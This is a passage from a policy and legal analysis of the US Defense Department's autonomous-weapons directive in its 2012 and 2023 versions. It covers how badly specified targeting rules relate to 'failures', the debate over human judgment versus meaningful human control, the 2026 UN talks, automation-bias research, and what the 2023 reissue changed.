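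The directive defines an unintended engagement separately from a failure, as force that damages "persons or objects that human operators did not intend to be the targets", including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The definition depends on whether the result matched what people intended, regardless of the system's design. The Federation of American Scientists' note described an unintended engagement as "resulting from such a failure", but the definition contains no such condition, so an engagement could be unintended even though nothing had failed.

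Most of the directive's relevant duties, from design and testing to the senior review, concern failures, so those duties don't apply to a bad rule unless it counts as a failure.

### Why a bad rule might be a failure

On a broad reading, a weapon fails whenever it can't do what the people responsible wanted, even if it follows its specification. This reading gives "intended" a different meaning from "designed". If the two meant the same thing, the drafters wouldn't have needed both words.

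The directive lists decoys as a cause of failure, which also supports the broad reading. Suppose an enemy puts out an inflatable tank with a heater inside, and a missile built to find warm, tank-shaped objects destroys it. The missile has followed its specification, because the decoy fits the description, yet the directive apparently counts this as a failure. If the missile instead hits a warm combine harvester of roughly the same shape, it's hard to see why that shouldn't be a failure too, merely because no enemy put the harvester there.

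A bad rule also fits two of the other listed causes fairly well, human error and unanticipated situations. Whoever wrote the 30-knot rule forgot about rescue boats, and nobody had anticipated the situation that the rescue boat created.

Scharre later used "failure" broadly, defining it in the 2016 report on operational risk as a situation in which an autonomous system "no longer is behaving in accordance with human operator intention". Scharre also observed that autonomous systems do precisely what people programmed them to do, which is maddening when that was the wrong thing. The report is good evidence of how the directive's lead drafter thought, but Scharre wrote it four years after the directive, at a think tank, and "no longer" suggests a system that used to behave properly. The report's examples of causes include malfunctions, bugs, hacking, changing conditions and human error, but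 don't explicitly include wrong requirements either.

The broad reading also fits Carter's motive. The reporters in the scene he imagined would probably find "the machine followed our rule" a worse explanation than "the machine broke". *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), likewise treats harm as unintentional when a weapon's designers and operators did not intend it, even if the machine was working perfectly.

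### Why it might not be

On a narrow reading, a failure is a departure from the design. "Degradation" and "loss" describe an ability that a system once had, and the gun never had the ability to spare fast rescue boats. "Inability" fits better but is still debatable, because the gun would have spared a boat at 36 knots if someone had set the threshold at 40. It was arguably able to do what the captain wanted but had the wrong instructions.

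Lawyers often interpret a general term by looking at the specific examples beside it. Nearly all the causes the directive lists are things that break a system, confuse its operators or come from the enemy. Read that way, "human error" could mean an operator's mistake, and an "unanticipated situation" could be an event such as a sandstorm that blinds a sensor. Decoys could be on the list because the directive requires weapons to work against adaptive adversaries, so they must be designed to resist tricks.

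The directive's remedies for failures are stronger evidence for the narrow reading. It calls for safeties (features that stop a weapon from firing when it shouldn't), anti-tamper mechanisms and information assurance (protecting data and networks). After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. The navy could seal the gun's computer, encrypt its data and retest every update, and the gun would still fire on the rescue boat at 36 knots. A safety could prevent the shot only if someone had already thought of fast rescue boats, and that person could have changed the rule instead.

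Under the directive's definition of a supervised weapon, operators must be able to stop an engagement, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". The word "including" implies that they may also need to stop a weapon that hasn't failed.

The broad reading also seems to confuse cause and effect. The directive treats failures as events or conditions that lead to unintended engagements, but if the gun's failure consists of shooting a boat the captain didn't want it to shoot, the failure and the unintended engagement are the same event. A defender of the broad reading can reply that the failure was the gun's inability to tell rescuers from attackers, which existed from the day the navy installed it. This reply seems right, but accepting it means treating a flaw in the gun's instructions as a flaw in the gun.

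The 2023 text is weak evidence for the narrow reading. It added a check on whether a weapon's target-selection logic accounts for risks to non-targets, and Scharre called this check new and important. The addition would have mattered less if the 2012 rules on failures had already required reviewers to examine target criteria. However, officials sometimes add words to make an existing duty clearer.

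The broad reading fits the definition better, mainly because the definition includes the words "as intended" and mentions decoys, but the narrow reading better matches the directive's instructions. A programme manager could accept that a bad rule is a failure and still find little guidance on how to look for one. Realistic testing might reveal a bad rule if the testers happen to include the right case. The only provision on requirements as such requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to "assess military requirements", including key performance parameters, but doesn't mention checking whether a requirement describes the wrong targets.

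The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Human Rights Watch cites, objected that the listed failures lie largely outside developers' control and so "show the weakness of the whole enterprise". His objection is reasonable for jamming, decoys and unexpected situations, but not for coding errors. The department does control requirements, which makes their absence from the list stranger.

### Testing the two readings

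The readings differ on only one of the four ways the warship's gun could hit the rescue boat, the case where the boat really is travelling at 36 knots. Two further cases are harder because the problem starts with the captain.

Suppose the captain gives a vague order to keep threatening boats away. The gun, still using the 30-knot rule, fires on a smuggler who is fleeing the coastguard at 38 knots. When asked whether this was the right target, the captain admits to never having thought about smugglers.

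Now suppose the captain's order is precise but mistaken. An intelligence report mistakes the local coastguard's boats for the attackers', so the captain has the crew set the gun to fire on boats of that type, and it hits one.

| Case | Unintended engagement? | Failure on the broad reading? | Failure on the narrow reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worn radar part turns 18 knots into 34 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
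| The code doesn't convert kilometres an hour to knots | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The sailor types 13 instead of 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes, through human error |
| The rescue boat is doing 36 knots | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Tornado fits the Patriot's broad missile criteria | Yes | Yes | No |
| The captain hadn't thought about smugglers | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| The captain mistakes coastguard boats for attackers | Probably not | No | No |

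The 36-knot shot can still be unintended even though the sailor switched on a gun set to attack every boat above 30 knots. Someone could argue that the sailor therefore intended every such boat as a target, but people don't intend everything that fits their instructions. If you ask a friend to throw out the papers on your desk, you don't intend to lose the cheque lying among them. Similarly, the Patriot crew approved a shot at the object behind a symbol on their screen, which was a Tornado, but they meant to hit a missile.

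Under the narrow reading, some of what went wrong at the battery in the Tornado case would still count as failures, such as the lack of working communications equipment, but the classification criteria would not. The aircraft's dead transponder was a malfunction, but the definition concerns the inability of "the system" to perform, and the transponder wasn't part of the Patriot.

In the smuggler's case, the captain had no clear intention to compare the shot with. Taken literally, the definition covers anything that operators "did not intend" to hit, and nobody intended to hit smugglers. But it would also cover an attacker on a jet ski if nobody had thought of jet skis, and the captain would be glad that the gun had stopped that attacker. It makes more sense to ask what the captain would have wanted, but the captain may have had no settled view about smugglers. The broad reading depends on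 the captain's intention, so it can't resolve the case, and the narrow reading resolves it only by ignoring what anyone wanted. The captain had only a general aim, but the gun had to be set with a number, so whoever chose 30 knots decided what would happen to smugglers, probably without realising it.

Neither reading covers the coastguard case. The gun did what its designers, the sailor and the captain all intended. The boat was the target, so the wording about collateral damage doesn't obviously apply. One could argue that the captain intended to hit only attackers, and that this boat wasn't one. The difference from the Tornado case is small, but the Patriot crew never meant to hit any aircraft, whereas the captain deliberately chose this type of boat. If a false belief about who is hostile makes an attack unintended, many mistaken attacks with ordinary rifles are unintended too, and better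 weapon design would do little to prevent them.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, uses a Ranger platoon's 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009 to argue for human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons. Judgment could help aboard the warship if a sailor recognised the coastguard's boats and had the time and authority to object. But it could also fail, because the order to fire on them was a human judgment too. The 2012 directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, so the captain and crew have a duty to question the intelligence report.

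## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central requirement, in both texts, is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". For example, a sailor who recognises the coastguard's boats can spare them only if the gun's design leaves the sailor something to decide. Neither glossary defines "appropriate levels of human judgment".

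The Congressional Research Service explains that "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires people to be involved in deciding "how, when, where, and why" to employ the weapon, but not to control it manually. They must also determine that this use will be careful and lawful. A human does not have to approve each shot, and the words "human in the loop" don't appear in the directive.

The directive requires weapons to be designed to allow human judgment, but a crew could still fire such a weapon without thinking. The 2012 text addresses that risk separately. It imposes a duty of care on anyone who operates a weapon and has the armed services certify that operators have trained to exercise judgment.

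### The American explanation

The fullest official account of the phrase is the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. It describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the kind of fighting, and can differ even between functions of the same weapon. Less human involvement is sometimes better, as with the Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis air defence system and the Patriot, which can hit an incoming missile much faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

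The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who reflexively approves every strike the computer recommends may control every part of the weapon yet exercise little judgment. Automation can free an operator from basic tasks, leaving more time to understand the situation. It can even take control from a person and still serve that person's intentions. The paper's example is an Air Force system that takes over a jet about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

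This example makes automation look easier than it is. Practically no pilot wants to fly into the ground, so the designers could write a simple rule. The designers of the warship's gun had a harder task because they had to define what counts as an attacker.

If nobody has to approve the shot, people must exercise their judgment earlier, when they program the weapon, set its limits and decide to use it. The weapon doesn't have to determine whether a target is lawful. Commanders can restrict it to an area that is a military objective as a whole, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as they would when aiming artillery. Engineers can also give it sensors that detect a "signature" that civilian objects generally lack, such as the emissions of an enemy radar.

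The United States says the aim is for machines to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. The paper counts accidental attacks that kill civilians or friendly forces as unintended engagements, which supports including both the 36-knot shot and the Tornado. Even an attack on an authorised target can be unintended if circumstances have changed since the authorisation, for example because of a ceasefire.

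The paper's practical measures are less suited to specification errors. They consist mainly of reliable engineering, testing, training, clear interfaces and reviews. The paper concludes from the Patriot shootdowns that operators make mistakes, which better training and adherence to procedure could prevent. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed procedure, and the paper doesn't mention the missile criteria that the RAF board criticised.

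### The case for "meaningful human control"

Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". One of its main promoters is Article 36, a British non-profit that shares its name with the treaty article requiring legal reviews of new weapons. The group's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) proposed strengthening those national reviews so that they assess whether a weapon allows such control.

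Human Rights Watch (2018) called "meaningful human control" the strongest formulation available. Most states at the talks spoke of "human control", and some added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to make clear that the control should be real. Human Rights Watch wanted the control to cover the selection and engagement of targets. The main difference is that the American phrase covers "the use of force" in general, so decisions that people made long before the attack can satisfy it.

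The United States objected that people interpret "human control" in too many ways for the term to be useful. It also argued that each weapon has its own controls, so a lesson about one may not apply to another. It added that existing weapons treaties aim to protect civilians and don't treat control as an end in itself, and that any detailed standard might soon be obsolete.

These objections have some merit, but the paper's best argument, about the operator who reflexively presses a button, applies only to "human control" without the word "meaningful". Campaigners added that word to exclude such an operator. "Appropriate" is also at least as vague as "meaningful", and the department that builds the weapons decides what is appropriate.

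To make the campaigners' phrase more precise, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed "if-then" rules. The "if" part would describe the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it performs its tasks, and the "then" part would set the human control that each use legally requires. They adapted five levels of control from Noel Sharkey, the committee's chair, whose *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) assessed such levels in light of the psychology of human reasoning. Under such a rule, the warship's gun might fire on its own at missiles in the open ocean but need a sailor's approval for each boat in a busy strait. Rules tied to missions and places would probably go out of date more slowly than rules tied to a particular technology.

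The two sides also disagree about responsibility. The United States argued that autonomous weapons leave no accountability gap, because machines are not moral agents and commanders remain responsible for using them. Holding commanders responsible may settle whom to blame, but it doesn't prevent errors. If an error comes from a rule that engineers wrote years earlier, the responsible commander may never have seen that rule.

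Scharre (2017) told the UN talks that the exact term mattered less than understanding why humans should be involved. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control" might well require the same thing for a defensive gun with a sailor at the screen. The choice of term matters more for a drone that someone launches in the morning to search for targets until evening. The launch could satisfy "appropriate levels of human judgment", but an advocate of meaningful human control would probably object that nobody controlled an attack the drone made that afternoon.

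### The wording in 2026

America's allies use both wording similar to the directive's and the rival phrase "meaningful human control". British military rules call for "appropriate human oversight", while a broader British policy endorses meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states jointly advocated meaningful human control at the UN talks. In 2026, The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, described the American, British and NATO wordings as "siblings", since all three rest on the same law of war.

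Negotiators at the UN talks tried to combine judgment and control. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, instead calls for "control and human judgment". Greece said it preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to a UN transcript of the talks.

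Several governments agreed to the phrase while limiting what it could require. In one United Nations transcript, Turkey said the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. In another, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, from a preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

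IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reported that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, cited the same Post article and listed other deletions, including a requirement that weapons operate in "predictable" and "reliable" ways. Losing the target review matters more for specification errors, because a weapon with a bad rule can be predictable and reliable, but a person reviewing its targets might notice that one is a lifeboat. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still considered the report from the talks a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

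A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). The US wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, arguing that existing law already governs the conduct of war. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* reports that the president of the Red Cross and the UN secretary-general had called for binding rules by the end of 2026.

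The campaign Stop Killer Robots, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement midway through the November review conference. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, gives the campaign's worldwide figure as 130, with only about a dozen states opposed. But the conference works by consensus, so one opponent can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Løvold's organisation campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives a similar account of the result. The states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules.

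### What judgment can do about a bad rule

Whether human judgment helps with a specification error depends largely on when people exercise it. Whoever chose 30 knots as the threshold for the warship's gun used human judgment and made the error in doing so. On the American account, that judgment also counts towards meeting the directive's requirement. Involving more people at this stage would help only if one of them thought of rescue boats.

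Limiting where a weapon can operate can make a bad target description harmless. If everything in an enemy headquarters complex is a lawful target, a weapon that stays inside can mistake a generator for a radar without hitting anything it shouldn't. No such area exists in a strait full of ferries. Even at the headquarters, friendly troops might capture the building or medics might arrive to treat the wounded. A time limit reduces this risk by leaving less time for such changes.

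Limits on target type are also specifications, so they can contain the same kind of error. A radar signature distinguishes a radar from a lorry fairly well, but not necessarily an enemy radar from a friendly one. For example, the missile that the F-16 fired near Najaf hit an American radar.

The decision to deploy the weapon may be the best chance to catch a bad rule. The captain has hours to think instead of seconds and, unlike the engineers, knows which strait the ship is about to enter. If a lifeboat station is nearby, the captain can raise the threshold or leave the gun off. This works only if the captain knows the rule and realises how it would treat a fast, friendly boat. The 2012 text requires training in a system's limitations, which ought to include its target criteria. Patriot crews in 2003 knew very little about their own system's criteria.

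The last opportunity for human judgment comes after the gun has selected a boat. At 36 knots, a boat covers two kilometres in about 108 seconds. In that time, the sailor needs information that doesn't come from the speed rule, such as a camera image of the lifeboat's markings, because the speed reading can only confirm that the boat is going faster than 30 knots. The sailor also needs the authority to stop a gun that is working correctly.

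The Cove describes a harder version of this problem. A commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's AI model recommends with a confidence of 0.94, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article proposes a short script for legal officers, whose first question is whether they can identify the target as lawful from evidence independent of the AI. This is the right question for finding a specification error, because the score presumably measures how well the target fits the model's criteria and could be just as high if those criteria were wrong.

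People may not ask such questions under pressure. The Cove cites reports that Israeli personnel took about 20 seconds to approve each recommendation from Lavender, an AI system that helped produce target lists in Gaza. The Israeli military rejects the reporting and describes Lavender as a database that helps human analysts. The article also cites the analyst Peter Layton, who argued in 2025 that AI encourages the people using it to favour what they can quantify and to choose easier targets.

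### How often people accept automated advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to a machine. They surveyed roughly 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the US, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds in each of ten rounds to identify an aircraft with some or all of its features obscured.

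After giving an answer, participants usually saw a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers told them the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that source as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. They also randomised whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them, so it understates how often they changed their answers when the advice disagreed. If the advice was wrong half the time, as the design implies, it contradicted about half of all first answers, however accurate those answers were. Assuming nobody changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, participants changed their answers in about 46 percent of disagreements.

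More skilled people deferred to the AI somewhat less. Participants who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent of the time for those with perfect practice scores. By the same arithmetic, even the perfect scorers may have changed their answers in about 36 percent of disagreements. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the overall rate of changed answers by only 1.7 percentage points, and harder pictures raised it by 3.5.

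Horowitz and Kahn's main finding was that people's likelihood of changing an answer after AI advice varied with their familiarity with AI. The estimated chance was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The fall among those with the most background is less certain, because three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a familiarity index that reached nearly 0.9.

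These rates don't by themselves prove *automation bias*, which means relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures correctly, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is almost guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser with extensive training. But the advice didn't reliably help. When people with low practice scores and the least background in AI changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, only about half of the changes were corrections, and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among low scorers with the most background in AI, nearly 70 percent were corrections.

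Trained operators would presumably recognise aircraft better than members of the public, and they would have far more at stake. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect a difference on this task, but five practice rounds are a poor substitute for military training. The experiment did, however, make independent judgment easier in one important respect than it was in Iraq. Participants saw the aircraft and committed to an answer before getting any advice, whereas the Patriot crew had the computer's label from the start and no picture of the Tornado.

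The experiment's wrong advice was also random, while a bad rule fails in the same kind of case every time. A crew could therefore learn to distrust the gun when it selects a fast boat near a lifeboat station, but only if someone had found the pattern and told them.

People can misjudge a target even when the weapon system's data is correct. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on its way to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. Crew members had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, but the ship's Aegis system had recorded an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had interpreted the data to fit the attack they expected. The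 captain had the authority to hold fire, and the ship's displays showed the correct altitude, but he relied on the crew's reports. Requiring another person's approval wouldn't have saved the airliner if that person had relied on the same reports, but a display that plainly showed the aircraft climbing might have.

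## What the 2023 reissue changed

The Department of Defense's January 2023 reissue kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the core definition of an autonomous weapon and the requirement that senior officials approve some weapons twice. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a Pentagon news story, quotes an unnamed official who called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Horowitz, whose office wrote the revision, called it "not a major policy change" in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. The department's announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, cited changes in the department and the world, and the rule that directives need periodic renewal.

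The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, and some of the new wording affects which weapons need approval and what reviewers must check. The table compares the clauses that matter most for unintended engagements.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing and training | "Ensure" that weapons perform | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do | Looser |
| Minimising failures | No stated stopping point | Reduce risk to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives | Arguably looser |
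| Semi-autonomous drone that loses its link | Must not select new targets | No specific rule | Looser for some designs |
| Exempt defence of bases and crewed platforms | Weapon is at the site or on board | Weapon can be elsewhere on a network | Fewer reviews |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | Needs senior review | Exempt if it targets only materiel | Fewer reviews |
| Targets of exempt defences | Anything except humans | Materiel (equipment) | Little or none |
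| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other conditions | Tighter |
| Target-selection logic | No separate check | Reviewers check the risks to non-targets | Tighter |
| After fielding (release to troops for use) | Retest when the system changes | Also monitor the environment | Tighter |
| Correcting behaviour | No specific rule | Prove that reprogramming is fast enough | Tighter |
| AI | No specific rules | Follow the AI Ethical Principles | Tighter |

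### Where "clarification" is accurate

Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, argues that the update added clarity without much change in substance. This is true of the procedure. Under the 2012 text, a programme office that thought its weapon might need senior review had no obvious place to ask. The 2023 text names an office that takes requests, includes a flowchart and sets up an advisory working group. It also defines "specific target group", which Scharre considers the most significant clarification because it helps distinguish semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones.

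Some edits matter less than they appear to. The reissue changed "shall" to "will", but a Pentagon official told campaigners that this was only to match the department's style guide. It also changed "human operator" to "operator". *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an academic article, argues that the operator could now be a machine, because although the glossary defines an operator as "a person", a person in law can be a company, which might act through AI. That seems far-fetched, since the directive still requires human judgment over the use of force. Scharre also dismisses the worry about "bots controlling bots".

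### Confidence and acceptable risk

Other edits weakened the requirements. The 2012 text required measures that would "ensure" weapons worked as anticipated, while the 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence" that they will, which Scharre notes is a softer standard. Human Rights Watch objects that the new wording seems to treat a weapon as robust enough once the department has taken the listed measures.

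The old wording required a guarantee that no test can provide, since a gun that makes the right decision about a thousand boats may still make the wrong one about the next. The new wording is more realistic, but it needs a threshold, which the directive doesn't give. Instead, the directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre expects this to help settle how safe a weapon has to be.

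The reissue added a sentence to the definition of failure, explaining that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets". Suppose a warship's gun fires at boats travelling above a set speed. Over the gun's life, a 30-knot threshold would stop 18 of 20 attacks and hit one rescue boat, while a 40-knot threshold would stop eight and hit none. The directive allows officials to weigh the ten extra attacks stopped against the rescue boat, but doesn't specify how, or who decides what is acceptable.

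*Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive* argues that the sentence sets a stricter standard than before, because the law of war generally treats honest and reasonable accidents as lawful, while the sentence permits only an acceptable level of them. The article acknowledges the opposite reading, that the law requires all feasible precautions and "acceptable levels" falls short of that. Human Rights Watch objects that for some weapons, such as those that target people, never engaging may be the right policy. Whether the standard is stricter depends on the level officials choose, which the directive doesn't require them to publish.

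The new sentence does strengthen the case for treating a bad rule as a failure. The narrow reading doesn't count the 36-knot shot as a failure, but the shot is an unintended engagement, and the 2023 text measures progress on failures by the risk of unintended engagements. A programme office that ignored bad rules would have to explain why it had left out the engagements they cause. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that the sentence only says how far the duty to reduce failures goes, without adding a new kind of failure, but that reading is strained because the sentence covers unintended engagements in general.

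The reissue also changed the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators didn't intend to target, while the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch worries that the new wording leaves out cases where a weapon harms civilians indirectly by damaging civilian infrastructure. A Pentagon official replied that the aim was to broaden the term. Both have a point. If an autonomous gun fires at a rescue boat and misses, there may be no damage, so the shot counts only under the new wording. Counting near misses gives the navy a chance to find the faulty rule behind the shot before anyone is killed. But indirect harm now counts only if it amounts to unacceptable collateral damage, which both definitions include.

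### More weapons without senior review

Calling the update a clarification is least convincing for the exemptions. The 2023 text extends the exemption for supervised defences to weapons elsewhere on a network and to weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. Scharre's example is an Aegis air defence system on an uncrewed vessel, which needed senior approval under the old text but doesn't under the new one. He also points out that, unlike the exemption for defending crewed vehicles, the one for uncrewed vehicles isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks.

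Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for self-defence. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them even though the cannon had never needed senior approval, but an operator would still have to supervise it. The exemption covers only materiel targets, but Scharre sees no substantive difference between that wording and the old bar on selecting humans, so it protects a tank's crew no better.

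The wider exemptions also exclude more weapons from the new check on target-selection logic, because that check is part of the senior review. The warship's gun defends a crewed ship, so it is probably exempt, and no senior official has to ask whether its 30-knot rule accounts for rescue boats. If the navy put the same gun on an uncrewed patrol boat, the 2012 text would have required a senior review, though not a specific check of the rule. Under the 2023 text, which added the check, the patrol boat is exempt from the whole review.

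### When the link fails

The 2023 text has no equivalent of the 2012 rule that a semi-autonomous drone must not choose new targets after losing communications. Scharre doesn't mention the deletion in his notes on the changes. By the time the rule was deleted, jamming had made such drones harder to use. In CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Horowitz cited electronic warfare in Ukraine and described autonomy as one way to cope with it. The interviewer, Gregory Allen, said that a remotely piloted system with a jammed link is either useless or autonomous.

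The 2023 text keeps part of the old rule in another form, exempting a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. Interviewed by Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz described Ukrainian drones that can continue an attack after jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre, perhaps using a library of permitted targets. A drone that continues to the tank its pilot chose would still be semi-autonomous. If it could instead attack any tank that matched the library, it would have an autonomous mode and would need senior review unless another exemption applied.

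The difference is greater for unintended behaviour. The 2012 rule required a design that prevented the weapon from selecting new targets, while the 2023 exemption depends on the modes the designers intended. Under the 2023 version, if a fault makes a jammed drone switch targets, only the general rules on failures and engagement limits apply.

Breaking Defense reports that if a networked defence loses its connection and nobody is on site, the weapon is still allowed to fire. This could save lives if an enemy had jammed the network before a missile attack, but the weapon could also kill people by mistake. The directive doesn't expressly grant this permission, and a weapon that nobody can reach arguably doesn't count as operator-supervised. The 2012 version avoided this problem by requiring people at the site.

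### Clauses that could catch a bad rule

Several of the additions could catch specification errors, but they apply to different weapons and at different times.

| Clause | Weapons it applies to | When it could help | Errors it could catch | Must harm occur first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area and conditions | All covered weapons | During an engagement | Any error that takes an attack outside the limits | No |
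| Check on target-selection logic | Those under senior review | Before formal development | Specification errors | No |
| Monitoring | All for environment; those under review for data and use | After fielding | Rules that no longer suit the circumstances | Not necessarily |
| Proof of fast reprogramming | Those under senior review | After someone finds an error | Coding and specification errors | Usually |
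| "Governable" principle | Those that use AI | During design and use | Any unintended behaviour that the system or its crew can detect | Usually, if it relies on switching off |

A limit on area can help even if nobody knows that a rule is bad. In the earlier example, a drone loses its link after an operator selects a truck full of rockets. If the operator has confined the attack to a depot and the truck drives to a clinic two kilometres away, the drone must break off or ask for instructions. The new clause also covers other "environmental and operational constraints", so a commander could, for example, rule out attacks in fog. Scharre concludes that the department can't field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. But the limit doesn't protect the rescue boat travelling at 36 knots, because the boat is inside the area the gun is supposed to defend.

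Of the requirements in either text, the check on target selection comes closest to making someone ask whether a rule picks out the right targets. Before formal development, senior officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, and the text lists "target selection and engagement logic" as an example of what to consider. Officials reviewing a weapon like the Patriot could take its criteria for an anti-radiation missile and ask which friendly aircraft would meet them. They could then identify the risk to a Tornado descending to its base with a failed transponder before anyone was hurt.

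This check may come too early, because the directive requires it before formal development but doesn't repeat it in the list of checks before fielding. Engineers may not have chosen the 30-knot threshold by the time officials examine the design. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. Scharre calls this addition "particularly consequential". But lowering the threshold from 30 knots to 25 might not count as substantial, even though it would put many more boats at risk. A programme office could also argue that a sailor with a stop button already "accounts for" the risk to rescue boats.

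When assessing human judgment, reviewers under the 2023 text consider the planning and use that the weapon's developers envision. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive* criticises this because troops may later use the weapon in other ways. Scharre welcomes it because a weapon's safety depends on how people use it. Scharre seems right about finding bad rules in the initial review, since reviewers can more easily notice a problem with a gun's speed threshold when they know the gun is planned for a strait full of ferries. The article's criticism becomes more serious after troops move the gun to a different strait.

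Monitoring could catch that later problem. The armed services must provide for monitoring that identifies when a change in a weapon's design or environment calls for more testing. The stated aim is confidence that the weapon will continue to "avoid unintended engagements". The duty doesn't depend on the word "failure", so it covers bad rules on either reading of the definition. For example, if a local company buys ferries that travel at 35 knots, the navy should find out and retest the gun before it fires on one.

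However, monitoring for changes can miss a rule that was wrong from the start. If fast rescue boats have always used the strait, there is no change to detect. Monitoring would have been more useful for the Patriot in 2003, because the system had moved into unfamiliar airspace.

The longer it takes to correct a bad rule after someone finds it, the more harm the rule can do. Suppose a navy has 50 guns, and each has a 1 in 500 chance per day of firing on a fast rescue boat. If the guns stay on, a correction that takes 30 days allows three more shootings on average, while one that takes three days allows 0.3.

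Before a weapon that needs senior review can be fielded, the 2023 text requires proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct "unintended system behaviors". For all AI weapons, whether or not they need senior review, it also requires tests of how quickly engineers can reprogram the algorithms on new data. It sets no time limit for either. Reprogramming usually helps only after an error has hurt someone, though a near miss or a study of recorded data might reveal it first.

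Fast corrections can create new errors, as when the standby order that commanders gave after the Tornado shootdown helped cause the F/A-18 shootdown ten days later. The 2023 text requires new tests after changes to a system, but the standby order changed the crews' procedure, not the software. The directive also requires periodic review of procedures, but a review might not happen within ten days.

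### The AI Ethical Principles

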